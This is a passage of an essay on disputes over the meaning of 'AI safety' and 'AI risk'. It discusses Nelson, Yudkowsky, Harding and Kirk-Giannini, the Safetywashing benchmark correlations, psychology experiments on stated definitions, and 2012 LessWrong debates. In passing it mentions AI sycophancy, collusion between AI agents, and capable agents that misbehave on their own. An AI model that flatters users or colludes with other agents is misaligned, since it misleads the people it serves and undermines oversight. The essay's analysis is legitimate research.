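Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that, on the contrary, the broad meaning came first. She said academic researchers worked out what safe algorithms required, and technology companies' trust and safety teams built on that work, always with a broad definition. Then, in late 2023, the United Kingdom announced an AI Safety Institute and tried to narrow the subject to technical questions about future advanced systems. The American government kept the broad meaning, which included young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers. If Nelson is right, Yudkowsky is the one who wants to change the term's meaning.

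The record supports Nelson's account of American policy. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, quotes Vice President Kamala Harris's call that November to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, finds that the 2022 Blueprint placed discrimination and bias under the heading of safety, although Nelson led the work on that document, so it is not independent evidence. Her account of British policy is less well supported. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) quotes the British institute's own overview of January 2024, which called for "sociotechnical infrastructure" to understand the risks of advanced AI. The British had limited the institute to advanced systems, but its work was apparently not limited to technical questions.

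"Always" is too strong in any case. People were studying biased algorithms long before 2023, but Albergotti reports that they saw themselves as working in a separate field, and that for most of the previous decade only a small group of people who worried about catastrophe used the term "AI safety". Engineers' usage also gives Nelson little support. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) says that system safety worked for decades to reduce physical harm to people, property and the environment. That meaning would not suit Yudkowsky either, because it covers the car crash as well as extinction and excludes only the unfair loan.

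Nelson's better argument, which does not depend on history, appears in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a July 2023 *Science* article by Lazar and Nelson. Governments had begun to look to AI safety researchers for answers, and Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on large models. Companies said they were investing heavily in the field even as they cut the teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. Such an approach studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, if a hospital's triage software does well in tests but tired nurses then stop checking its advice, an engineer who looks only at the software will miss the danger.

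Someone who cares only about extinction could accept this as a point about method. The Uber crash came from commercial pressure as well as software, and a worse disaster might too. But Lazar and Nelson also say that making AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy, and a reader can agree with them about method while rejecting those goals.

### A definition by harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's *What Is AI Safety?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) gives the most careful defence of the broad meaning. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on biased hiring software therefore belongs to the field as fully as work on bioterrorism. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say terminology matters only because a field's boundaries affect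 what its members read, whom they work with and whom politicians consult as experts.

The definition does exclude research on who may legitimately hold power over AI and research on justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Explaining a decision to an applicant simply because she is owed an explanation isn't safety work either, nor is designing AI that would make a good society better.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept people believe they are applying (the "manifest" concept) from the one that governs how they sort cases (the "operative" concept). They think many AI safety researchers profess the Safety Conception but don't act on it. As evidence of what researchers profess, they quote several definitions, including one from Amodei and colleagues' influential 2016 paper and one from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both definitions refer to "unintended"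 behaviour, so read literally they exclude a terrorist whose AI system does exactly what he wants. This puts them closer to Barnett's "accidental technical AI risk" than to the Safety Conception.

*What Is AI Safety?* describes two trends as evidence of the operative concept. One is the "Catastrophic Conception", under which AI safety deals only or mainly with catastrophes from future systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite a 2024 study of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, who say its practitioners are interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", and a paper in which Dalrymple and colleagues describe the AI safety problem as a threat to humanity's survival or control of its future. They add that this conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety", which is a problem for Nelson, whose side they take. Their quotations show that the narrow usage exists but not how common it is.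 Some are also weaker evidence than others. One paper defines its field as making AI more beneficial "with emphasis on" long-term and extreme risks, which doesn't exclude other risks.

They also cite the researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote an introduction to "AGI safety" (AGI is AI that can do most of what people can do). They take him to mean the field that others call AI safety, and so to reject the Safety Conception. He could equally have been choosing a specific name for a specific worry, as Aguirre recommends. But they oppose any separate discipline for existential risk from advanced AI, whatever its name, so two clear names would satisfy Yudkowsky without resolving their complaint.

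The other trend, the "Engineering Conception", treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards, estimate how likely each is and reduce the total risk. Weidinger and colleagues hoped in 2023 that this approach would bring the ethics and safety communities together. Harding and Kirk-Giannini object that a field defined by engineering methods would have no room for philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power, or for proposals to license the largest models. Such a definition would exclude much of the work on preventing extinction and some of the work on social harms.

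### Why they prefer the broad concept

They judge each conception of AI safety by whether it explains why the field's recognised research programmes belong together and whether using it would help to reduce harm.

For the explanatory purpose, they point out that most technical work consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection with catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text its developers trained it on. The Catastrophic Conception separates problems that share a cause. It also encourages a kind of gatekeeping, since two teams might run nearly the same experiment and only the team that added an argument about future systems would be doing "AI safety". A concept wider than the Safety Conception would fail because it would include projects with no common aim.

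For the practical purpose, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and politicians consult its experts on the same basis. The second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the second and third to prevent less harm, because they exclude some good projects before anyone has compared them with the rest. They add that a company could profess concern about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

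They anticipate the objection that the unrestricted community would neglect extinction. They answer that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority. If it prevents more harm than other work, it will still be chosen, and if it doesn't, the narrow community was already the less safe one. They suspect that it doesn't. They conclude that research on social harms and on catastrophes should appear at the same conferences, that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders should support work that makes no reference to catastrophe.

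Part of this argument is mathematical. If a committee can choose from every project in the narrow field and some others, its best choice can't be worse than the best choice from the narrow field alone. But that holds only if the committee can tell which projects are best and has the same budget either way.

A committee would find it very hard to rank the projects, because it would have to weigh thousands of unfair loan decisions, which it can count, against a probability of extinction on which experts differ enormously. It might well favour what it can measure. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that technical work is much easier to assess when it is done on existing systems. They offer this as a reason for breadth, but Yudkowsky could use it to argue for a separate budget, which would protect the work that a mixed committee finds hardest to judge.

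The budget could also change. Suppose donors who fear extinction give £10 million a year to "AI safety", and that under the broad meaning 60% of the field's money still goes to preventing extinction. If the total stays at £10 million, that work gets £6 million. If the broader field attracts £20 million, that work gets £12 million, which is more than before despite its smaller share. If the original donors feel deceived and the total drops to £8 million, it gets £4.8 million. We can't tell from the three imaginary communities which of these would happen.

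### Does a shared name move money and attention?

The direct evidence is thin. Lazar and Nelson observed that companies were funding AI safety while they cut other teams, but the companies might have made the same cuts even if the two kinds of work had shared a name. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, describe AI safety and AI ethics as competing for scarce attention and funding. They compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers but did not trace any funding. About half of the papers came from the two main ethics conferences and half from earlier reviews, laboratories and researchers associated with safety.

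Their results support Harding and Kirk-Giannini on the continuities, but also Yudkowsky's view that some of the problems are different. They highlight seven kinds of risk that both literatures address, including malicious use, poor benchmarks and weak governance. The wording of the two literatures has also grown more alike over the years, with the safety papers moving towards the ethics papers, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may have contributed to this by making everyone's prose more uniform. Yet researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same topic. When ethics researchers study explanations of AI decisions, they tend to ask whether the person affected can understand the explanation and act on it, while safety researchers more often ask whether it helps them to monitor and control the model. Almost all the work on algorithmic management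 in the workplace comes from ethics researchers, and almost all the work on collusion between AI agents comes from safety researchers.

A shared conference would not necessarily bring the two groups together either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe a "compartmentalized coexistence" in which the groups attend the same meetings but talk past each other, and either can cite the other's concerns as cover without changing what it does.

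Albergotti's fear about politics has proved more accurate. By June that year, Axios had published *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024). Krueger writes that the Trump administration and technology interests have since conflated AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss concerns about unemployment, killer robots and extinction, though he isn't sure how well this has worked. He thinks the conflation was easier because early safety work on language models had made racial and gender bias a major target. If so, the association came partly from what developers did to their models, and a narrow definition in researchers' papers might not have prevented it.

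The narrow meaning also has political drawbacks. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* warns that this meaning can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and can alienate practical lawmakers who think they are hearing science fiction. To test whether the name affects funding, researchers could send funders the same proposals under different headings and compare the awards.

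### Capability gains presented as safety gains

A broad name might also do harm by letting a company present an ordinary product improvement as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this practice in *Safetywashing*. They gave each language model a single capability score, which combined its results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then checked whether more capable models also did better on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to score worse on safety. Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models.

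| Safety test | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI whose work people cannot easily check | 88.8% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Bias | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
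| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests closely tracked capability. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a larger model, and then announce progress on safety. Limiting the definition to extinction would not prevent this misuse. The tests for alignment and the supervision of very capable systems, both central concerns of people who fear extinction, were among those that tracked capability most closely. Most of the tests for bias, the subject that Yudkowsky and Albergotti wanted to move elsewhere, tracked it only weakly.

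A high correlation doesn't show that a property is unimportant. Drivers still need brakes, even though brakes may improve along with the rest of the car. Ren and colleagues argue that working on a property that improves anyway is a poor use of safety researchers' time, and that its improvement is poor evidence of special effort by the developer. They propose a narrow definition that limits AI safety research to goals that are measurably separate from general gains in capability. This definition divides the work of both camps, including some research on bias and some on weapons, but excluding some of what is called alignment.

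Ren and colleagues also found that stating limits on a test's use did little good. The BBQ bias test includes a set of unambiguous questions, clearly described as a contrast to the ambiguous ones. Scores on this set have a 76.8% correlation with capability, yet Google DeepMind reported them as a measure of safety. Ren and colleagues conclude that norms about how to use a test are weak when people gain by breaking them, and they recommend tests designed to control for capability. We can't tell from a couple of examples how often people ignore such statements, but Google DeepMind could have read this one.

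More recent work makes the 2024 correlations look less general. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, finds that among models from the same organisation, the correlation between capability and safety is sometimes positive, sometimes negative, and close to zero on average. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary evidence from several tests that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. On such tests, a gain in capability would look like a loss of safety. Developers can still mislead people with a good score, because most tests cover only dangers that somebody has already listed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found this limitation in 81% of the 210 tests it covered.

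### The disagreement without the word

Chalmers's method of dropping the disputed word helps to sort these arguments. Restated without the word "safety", Yudkowsky's claim is that extinction and unfair lending are different problems, which Nelson has no reason to deny. Yudkowsky can likewise accept Nelson's claim that people were working on harmful algorithms before 2023. Their dispute over what "AI safety" has always meant is mostly verbal, and speakers can avoid it by naming the danger they mean, as Aguirre advises.

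Changing the vocabulary would not settle other parts of the dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that researchers who study deception by AI systems can learn from those who study misinformation, whereas Albergotti would keep work on bioweapons apart from work on diversity. Observing joint and separate teams at work could help show who is right. Yudkowsky also disagrees with Harding and Kirk-Giannini about how much harm a funder would prevent by spending another million pounds on extinction risk instead of bias. The answer depends on how likely extinction is, how far research can reduce the danger and how much weight future people deserve. A narrow definition of "AI safety" might decide which department receives the application, but the funder would still have to divide the money between departments.

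## Experiments on whether a stated definition changes what people mean

Yudkowsky and Nelson could argue about what "AI safety" should mean without knowing whether anyone would follow the definition they settled on. Psychologists and philosophers have studied whether people follow stated definitions of other words, including "blue", "bullying", "zombie" and "planet". Most of their experiments apply to AI only by analogy, but they measure things that Barnett and Dai had to guess, such as whether people still think of the old meaning after reading a definition.

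### Standards that drift

People can widen a category even when they don't want to. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, using seven experiments with Harvard students. In the simplest, 21 students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time for half a second each, and pressed a key to say whether each dot was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some students, about half the dots came from the blue half of the range throughout. For the others, the share from the blue half began to fall after 200 trials and ended at 6%. By then these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier said were not, while the first group's answers had hardly changed.

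When clear cases become rare, in other words, people begin to count doubtful ones. Levari and colleagues found the same pattern in judgements about harm. They showed 48 students 800 computer-generated faces, and students who saw fewer and fewer threatening faces began to see a threat in faces they had earlier passed as harmless. Another 84 students played members of a research ethics board, each ruling on 240 short proposals. For some of them the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and those students ended up rejecting more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start. (One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant, tell them that it relieved itching, and record how they reacted when it caused itching instead.)

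This is a small-scale example of vertical creep, and it could easily affect someone who sorts incident reports for an AI company. If dangerous incidents became rare, she might start filing rude answers as dangerous, and the improvement would not show in her yearly totals.

The tendency to widen a category as its clear cases become rarer is a poorer explanation of how "AI risk" might have spread from extinction to car crashes. AI has never caused human extinction, so those cases can't have become rarer. If the clear cases are frauds and crashes, they may well be becoming more common, which should lead people to apply the term more narrowly. In an experiment with 22 students, those who saw the share of blue dots rise from 6% to 50% became less willing to call a dot blue.

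### A warning, an instruction and ten dollars

Levari and colleagues also tried to prevent the drift, though only with the dots. They warned some of a group of 39 students that blue dots would become less common, but those students still widened their idea of blue. A sudden fall in the number of blue dots, which people might have been expected to notice, had much the same effect on a group of 37 as a gradual one.

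In a further experiment with 91 students, blue dots became rare for three groups and stayed common for a comparison group. The first group received no special instruction. Students in the second were told to do their best to give the same answer if they saw the same dot again. Those in the third were told this too, and also that the five most consistent people in the study would each get $10. Answers drifted in all three groups, relative to the comparison group.

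The groups drifted by different amounts. The paper's supplement gives a coefficient for how far each group's pattern of answers departed from that of the students who saw no change. It was 21.98 for students with no special instruction, 27.84 for those who had only the instruction, and 15.34 for those who also had a small chance of $10. The units mean little by themselves, but the coefficient was about 30% smaller with the chance of money than with no instruction, and larger with the instruction alone. These differences were statistically significant. The chance of money was a weak incentive, however. The groups were also small, and it is hard to see why a request for consistency would make people less consistent, so that part of the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

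None of these students had a definition. An instruction to be consistent doesn't specify where blue stops, so a student trying to follow it has to remember a standard she never put into words. The experimenters could have left a reference dot on the screen and asked her to call a dot blue only if it was at least as blue as the reference. A written definition of "AI risk" is meant to work the same way. The experiments therefore show that trying to be consistent does little to keep a category from shifting, which is, if anything, a reason to want a definition.

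Not every definition would help, though. Suppose the ethics board had followed the rule that a proposal is unethical if it exposes people to serious harm. As the worst proposals disappeared, the students might have lowered their standard for "serious" and still rejected the itching plant proposal. A definition of AI risk that relies on the word "catastrophic" has the same weakness, which specifying a number of deaths would avoid.

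### Correction after each answer

Some later work has extended the finding from the colour of dots to more important judgements. Dolan (2022), in *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization of thin*, describes a McGill University study in which a surplus of thin bodies changed what women judged to be a normal weight. The evidence was mixed. Svoboda and Metskas (2024), in *Report #11*, point out that two of the study's hypotheses had non-significant results and criticise the paper for not discussing what this meant for its overall claims.

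Other researchers had long found the reverse of Levari's effect. When people search images for something rare, they usually become stricter about what counts and miss more of what they are looking for (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021). Such misses are serious in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, where well under 1% of cases contain a target, according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). When people don't know beforehand how common the targets are, telling them after each answer whether they were right can change the direction of the effect, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, which is about recognizing cancerous blood cells.

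Levari and colleagues could not have marked their students' answers in this way, because they held that "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer. A definition supplies one. If a journal has defined "AI risk" as extinction caused by AI, an editor who returns an article about fraud teaches the writer something that the glossary alone may not have. But writers who have had several articles returned may become too strict and leave out cases that the definition covers, such as an engineered pandemic that a terrorist designed with AI. The sizes of these effects for blood cells are not a guide to their sizes for vocabulary, but enforcing a definition case by case is a different treatment from having people read it once.

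### Bullying, with and without a definition

An experiment in Canadian schools tests the question more directly, because the experimenters gave participants a definition. Researchers generally define bullying as aggression that is intentional, repeated and directed at someone weaker. But when psychologists in southern Ontario asked 854 pupils to finish the sentence "A bully is ...", 92% mentioned bad behaviour of some kind, while only 26% mentioned a difference in power, 6% repetition and 1.7% intention.

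These pupils were about half of a sample of 1,767, aged 8 to 18, from nine schools. The psychologists had randomly assigned 71 classes either to write their own account of a bully or to read a standard definition. The definition listed examples, such as hitting, threats, nasty notes and refusing to talk to someone. Under this definition, the victim finds it hard to defend himself, and the odd fight between two students of about the same strength is not bullying. Everyone then rated how often they had been bullied in the past week, and how often they had bullied others, from 0 (never) to 4 (five times or more).

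Pupils who had read the definition reported being bullied less than pupils who had written their own account, averaging 0.43 on the scale against 0.54. Boys who had read the definition reported bullying others more than boys who had not, averaging 0.59 against 0.41. The definition made no detectable difference to how much girls reported bullying others.

A definition can evidently lead people to count less in some cases and more in others. The psychologists suggested that people are quick to notice when others reject them and so count too much of it as bullying, but judge their own conduct generously and count too little. If so, the definition would correct both tendencies. The sentence about fights between equals may also have led pupils to drop some complaints, and the list of examples may have reminded boys that leaving somebody out counts. A definition of AI risk might have similarly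 mixed effects, since "human extinction caused by AI" is narrower than some readers' idea of the term and broader than others'.

The evidence is weaker than the number of pupils suggests. The difference in reported victimisation is about a tenth of a standard deviation and barely statistically significant (p = 0.047). The psychologists assigned whole classes but analysed pupils as if each had been assigned individually. Because classmates share the same bullies, this makes chance differences look more significant than they are, and a more cautious analysis might have found no significant difference. Pupils without the definition had also just spent some minutes writing about bullies, which may have brought incidents to mind. A lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate either, because nobody checked the reports against what had happened in the playground.

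We also can't tell from the experiment whether pupils used the word differently the next day. The researchers' definition has not caught on in ordinary speech. A definition can make a questionnaire easier to interpret without changing how the people who fill it in normally use the word.

### When the familiar sense survives

Readers who accept a new definition may still have the old meaning in mind. Philosophers who study this use riddles like the following. A father dies in a car crash and his injured son is taken to hospital, where the surgeon says, "I can't operate, he's my son." Many people are puzzled because, on hearing the word "surgeon", they assumed a man, although no one told them so and they would deny that surgeons have to be men.

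According to *Zombie Intuitions* (Fischer and Sytsma, 2021), such assumptions are hardest to suppress when one sense of a word is much more familiar than the rest and the new sense keeps only some of the familiar sense's features. Features that usually occur together activate one another in the mind, so the features that still apply reactivate the ones readers are trying to drop. Fischer and Sytsma call the result linguistic salience bias.

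Their example is "zombie", which philosophers of mind use for an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves exactly like one, but has no conscious experience. Some argue that if we can conceive of such a being, consciousness must be something more than the physical. This stipulated sense has little in common with the zombies of horror films, which rot, shuffle and eat people. Over 80% of the uses of "zombie" in a sample of American English had the film sense, so readers of the philosophy have to ignore the rotting flesh but keep the lack of an inner life.

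Fischer and Sytsma therefore compared the label "zombie" with the label "duplicate". Frankish (2022) reports that people were significantly more likely to call the beings conceivable when they were called "zombies". Liu (2022), in *All is Dark Inside*, adds that most participants did not find the "duplicates" conceivable. If participants had relied only on the definition, the choice of name should not have mattered.

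Chalmers (2022), who made the zombie argument famous, found this unsurprising. Philosophers stipulate that a zombie isn't conscious, whereas "duplicate" leaves the matter open, so people who read "zombie" should be readier to imagine a being without consciousness. His objection has some force, because film zombies and philosophical zombies both lack an inner life, and a reader who follows the stipulation will therefore give the same answer as one who is thinking of a film. Stronger evidence of the film's influence would be readers drawing a conclusion that the stipulation rules out, such as that a philosopher's zombie twin would attack people. Fischer and Sytsma predict that readers do draw such conclusions, but comparing the two labels doesn't isolate them.

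Work on the verb "appear" avoids this difficulty. When philosophers say that a round coin seen from the side "appears elliptical", they mean only to describe how it looks. In everyday speech, saying that something appears elliptical to someone usually implies that they think it is elliptical. Early questionnaires suggested that readers draw this conclusion even where the context rules it out. Sytsma (2019) objected that participants had been told to answer as fast as they could, so that they would respond within five seconds, while philosophers spend far longer on such cases. He also proposed a different explanation of the findings and, as *Response to Sytsma and Roberts Allen Schmidtke* (2019) acknowledges, presented his own data.

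Sytsma then worked with the researchers he had criticised. Fischer, Engelhardt and Sytsma (2020), in *Inappropriate stereotypical inferences*, agreed that questionnaires alone could not rule out other explanations. They asked readers how plausible the sentences were and also recorded their eye movements. A reader who has silently drawn a conclusion should slow down on reaching words that contradict it. The results supported the view that people take "appears" to imply belief, even where the writer has excluded that meaning. Fischer and Engelhardt, in *Lingering stereotypes*, found a similar result by measuring readers' pupils, which widen with mental effort. In certain conditions, competent speakers made inferences they knew to be inappropriate.

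Barnett's proposal might meet those conditions. Someone who knows about dangerous AI mainly from the Terminator films would have to keep the idea of a machine that turns on its makers but drop its hatred of them. Salience bias would then explain why readers who accept the definition might go on imagining malice. The same could happen to an official who usually sees "AI risk" in papers on fraud and would have to keep the idea of harm without the fraud. However, nobody in these experiments read anything about AI, and the bias depends on one sense being far more familiar than the others, which may not be true of "AI risk" for every audience.

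If the bias applies, a new label would be safer than a new definition of an old one. Fischer himself concludes that reformers should avoid new senses that require people to suppress part of a word's dominant sense. This supports Dai's wish for a new shorthand for technical accidents over Barnett's plan to reserve "AI risk" for them.

### Pluto, and birds as dinosaurs

All these participants answered soon after reading the words in question, but someone who wants to change a vocabulary needs the change to last. In *Conceptual Revision in Action*, Landes and Reuter (2025) tested whether a new meaning lasts by teaching it to people and questioning them later, in what looked like an unrelated survey. They chose "planet" and "dinosaur", whose scientific use differs from common belief. Astronomers no longer count Pluto as a planet, because it has not cleared its orbit of debris, and palaeontologists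 count birds as dinosaurs.

Landes and Reuter recruited 730 people online and gave each of them one short lesson. Some read about 200 words on one of the two topics, and others read a longer piece with pictures. Of the 730, 560 took the second survey between an hour and a half and three days later, half of them within about five hours. The survey came from a different account and looked different. Landes and Reuter excluded 12 people who guessed its purpose. For comparison, they gave the same survey to 361 people who had received no lesson.

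The survey tested what participants meant by "planet" or "dinosaur" in three ways. Some participants sorted items into planets and non-planets, or dinosaurs and non-dinosaurs. Others completed a sentence that began "Pluto is ..." or "Dinosaurs are ...", and the rest listed three characteristics that came to mind. An answer counted as contradicting the lesson if it put Pluto among the planets, left a seagull out of the dinosaurs or described dinosaurs as extinct. The table shows where participants who received a lesson differed from those who didn't.

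| Task in the later survey | "Planet" | "Dinosaur" |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting items | Clear change (p < 0.001) | Clear change (p < 0.001) |
| Completing a sentence | Clear change (p = 0.003) | No clear change (p = 0.089) |
| Listing characteristics | Clear change (p = 0.005) | No clear change (p = 0.38) |

So a lesson of two or three minutes can change how adults apply a word some hours later, when they don't know they're being tested. This is the best evidence here that definitions can work. But people who had learned that a seagull is a dinosaur were still about as likely as anyone else to think of dinosaurs as extinct. They could apply the new meaning when sorting a list but fell back on the old one when speaking freely. This would fit earlier research on learning, mentioned by Landes and Reuter, in which the scientific concept appeared to suppress the everyday one without replacing it.

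The difference between sorting and speaking matters for "AI risk". An official who checks funding applications against a definition is sorting, with the definition in front of her. A journalist who writes about AI a week after reading the definition is completing sentences. The definition may therefore work well for the official but do very little to change how the journalist uses the term.

"Planet" may have changed more than "dinosaur" because removing Pluto narrows a category, while adding birds widens one. Landes and Reuter suggest that people may find narrowing easier because children learn words by gradually restricting them. (A small child may call every boy "brother" at first.) If narrowing were easier, removing terrorists from "AI risk" would be easier than adding them, which would help Barnett's case.

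But a follow-up survey of 180 people gives some support to two other explanations. First, the new meaning of "dinosaur" required people to group together things that look quite unlike each other. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated Pluto's similarity to a typical planet at 0.45 and an eagle's similarity to a typical dinosaur at −1.17. Second, the lesson about Pluto may mostly have reminded people of something they had half accepted. In the survey, 49% already agreed that Pluto is technically not a planet, while only 16% agreed that eagles are technically dinosaurs. Because the two words differ in all these ways, we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered.

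The design has other weaknesses. Almost a quarter of the people who received a lesson never took the second survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the new recruits Landes and Reuter compared them with. Dividing the sample among two words and three tasks left about 60 untaught people for each comparison, so the study could have missed a modest effect on "dinosaur". The text-only lesson on Pluto changed answers only on the sorting task, while the lesson with pictures changed answers on all three tasks, but the difference between the two lessons was not statistically significant.

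A greater obstacle for "AI risk" is that no authority backs any definition of it. Landes and Reuter quoted NASA and *Scientific American*, and they chose which words to test partly because scientists broadly agree about them. Someone who read that "AI risk" excludes terrorism could find an equally qualified person who says it includes terrorism. Landes and Reuter also remark that philosophers who design better concepts have mostly tried to spread them by publishing academic articles. A comment thread on LessWrong may be no worse a method, but it reaches the same kind of audience.

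### Stories of extinction and concern for other harms

One experiment on AI itself tests whether talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is doing now. People who favour the broad meaning of AI safety often suspect that it does, and this suspicion is behind much of the dispute over names. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes a version of the argument in which the talk increases excitement about AI and investment in it, and so distracts from present harms. The paper raises doubts about each step. ChatGPT may have brought in the investment by itself, for instance, and the investment may then have led people to worry more about extinction. More investment also need not distract anyone from present harms.

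Hoes and Gilardi tested the psychological part of the claim by exposing participants to accounts of existential risk from AI. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. Worrying more about one danger does not seem to make people worry less about another.

This removes one objection to a narrow definition, but only as it applies to individual readers. If researchers reserved "AI risk" for extinction, their readers would not necessarily stop caring about biased lending. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation. A committee with a fixed budget has to give something up to add a project, even if its members can take on a new worry without dropping an old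 one. The participants also read accounts of a danger, not definitions of a term, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have taken "AI risk" to mean in a grant announcement.

An experiment could test this with Landes and Reuter's method. One group would read an announcement that a foundation will spend £10 million on "AI risk", a second would read the same announcement with a one-sentence definition, and a third would read a version with a plain description instead of the term. The next day, a survey about charities in general would ask them what the foundation does. If the first two groups gave similar answers, Barnett's norm would be of little use to outsiders. If the third group answered much more accurately than the second, that would lend some support to Yudkowsky's advice to drop the word.

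### Participants with nothing to gain

Such an experiment would still test people who have no reason to misuse the word. The students who judged dots, the Ontario pupils and the online volunteers had no stake in whether a category was wide or narrow. When Levari and colleagues offered money, it was for keeping the meaning steady. We can therefore learn something from these experiments about confused uses of a term, but almost nothing about strategic ones.

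They are also short. Levari's students finished in one sitting, and even Landes and Reuter waited no more than about three days. A norm about "AI risk" would have to survive for years, while people who had never heard of it went on using the phrase in their own ways. Teaching one person at a time can't reproduce that, because each participant hears the new meaning from the experimenter and doesn't hear the old one from colleagues in between. (The Ontario psychologists did assign whole classes, but they questioned them at once.)

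Experimenters could at least give participants a motive to stretch the term. They might give each participant a project on voice-cloning fraud or biased lending, ask them to apply to a fund for "AI risk", and pay those whose applications succeed. Half would see a call for proposals that defines the term as extinction caused by AI. The experimenters could then count how many applicants in each half present fraud or biased lending as a threat to humanity, how many withdraw, and how many make the same exaggerated claim under another name, such as "AI harm". In some sessions, a reviewer would quote the definition to applicants who ignored it. The difference between those sessions and the rest would measure how much critics and officials add to a definition's effect.

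## Whether "AI risk" has already expanded

Dai told Barnett in 2020 that "AI risk" had been a broad term from the beginning. We can test this claim against old posts and reports, but not through experiments with dots and dinosaurs. To show that the term has expanded, we need cases to which speakers once refused to apply it, and some sign that the same speakers, or people who learned the term from them, apply it to those cases now. Recent examples of broad use would not be enough. Written refusals are rare because people seldom write down what they don't mean, but an argument on LessWrong in 2012 contains a few.

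### What the term covered in 2012

Muehlhauser opened his series that year with the risk that AI would cause human extinction, and he mostly kept to dangers of that size. His history of the subject, in another part of the series, runs from Samuel Butler's 1863 warning that machines would make humans the inferior race, through Alan Turing, to the mailing lists of the 1990s, where enthusiasts for future technology discussed machines that could improve themselves. He came closest to saying what AI risk excluded when he distinguished this "AI risk literature" from a "machine ethics literature" on how to make machines, including quite limited ones, behave morally. He thought communication between the two had been poor. An article on how a care robot should treat its patients, for example, would have belonged to machine ethics.

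*Against "AI risk"*, the post that criticised the title of his series, was by Dai himself. It listed five dangers that Dai thought LessWrong neglected because it was preoccupied with a sudden AI disaster. Three were a biological or nanotechnological disaster, a highly destructive war, and the spread of bad philosophies that override our values. The other two involved "uploads", human minds copied into computers. Uploads might multiply until they could barely subsist, or a single ruling upload might become fixed in a form far worse than what the universe could support.

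Carl Shulman, who had studied many such dangers, replied that most of these were forms of AI risk "by my lights", and went through the list. Both upload scenarios counted, because a brain emulation is an artificial intelligence by the standard definitions. Changes in the values of our posthuman descendants could sensibly count too. Biological and nanotechnological disasters did not. (He thought war unlikely to destroy all life without the help of AI, biotechnology or nanotechnology, and did not classify it.)

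Dai answered that people who heard "AI risk" thought of something much narrower, a newly built AI that rapidly destroys civilisation. He pointed to two recent posts that used the phrase this way, and to a chapter in which Yudkowsky treated uploading as an alternative to AI. Shulman replied only "Yes" when Dai asked whether this was enough evidence that many people had a narrower meaning in mind than Shulman did, and whether he could see why a newcomer would get the same impression.

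So the man who told Barnett in 2020 that the term had always been broad had argued in 2012 that people understood it narrowly. These claims don't quite contradict each other, since the earlier one described what listeners imagined and the later one relied on what he took to be a definition. A word can have a broad definition and still bring one typical case to mind, as "surgeon" does in the riddle. But his two statements make it hard to speak of a single original meaning. Two well-informed people on the same site disagreed in the same year about what the term covered.

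They disagreed about kinds of danger, though, and hardly at all about severity. Every item on Dai's list threatened the whole future of humanity. Another commenter thought existential risk was too narrow a concern because it left out a disaster that killed 99% of people and returned the rest to hunting and gathering for a few thousand years. Using "AI risk" for fraud, an unfair loan or a car crash extends the term to harms far less severe than any that Dai and Shulman sorted, regardless of who was right about uploads.

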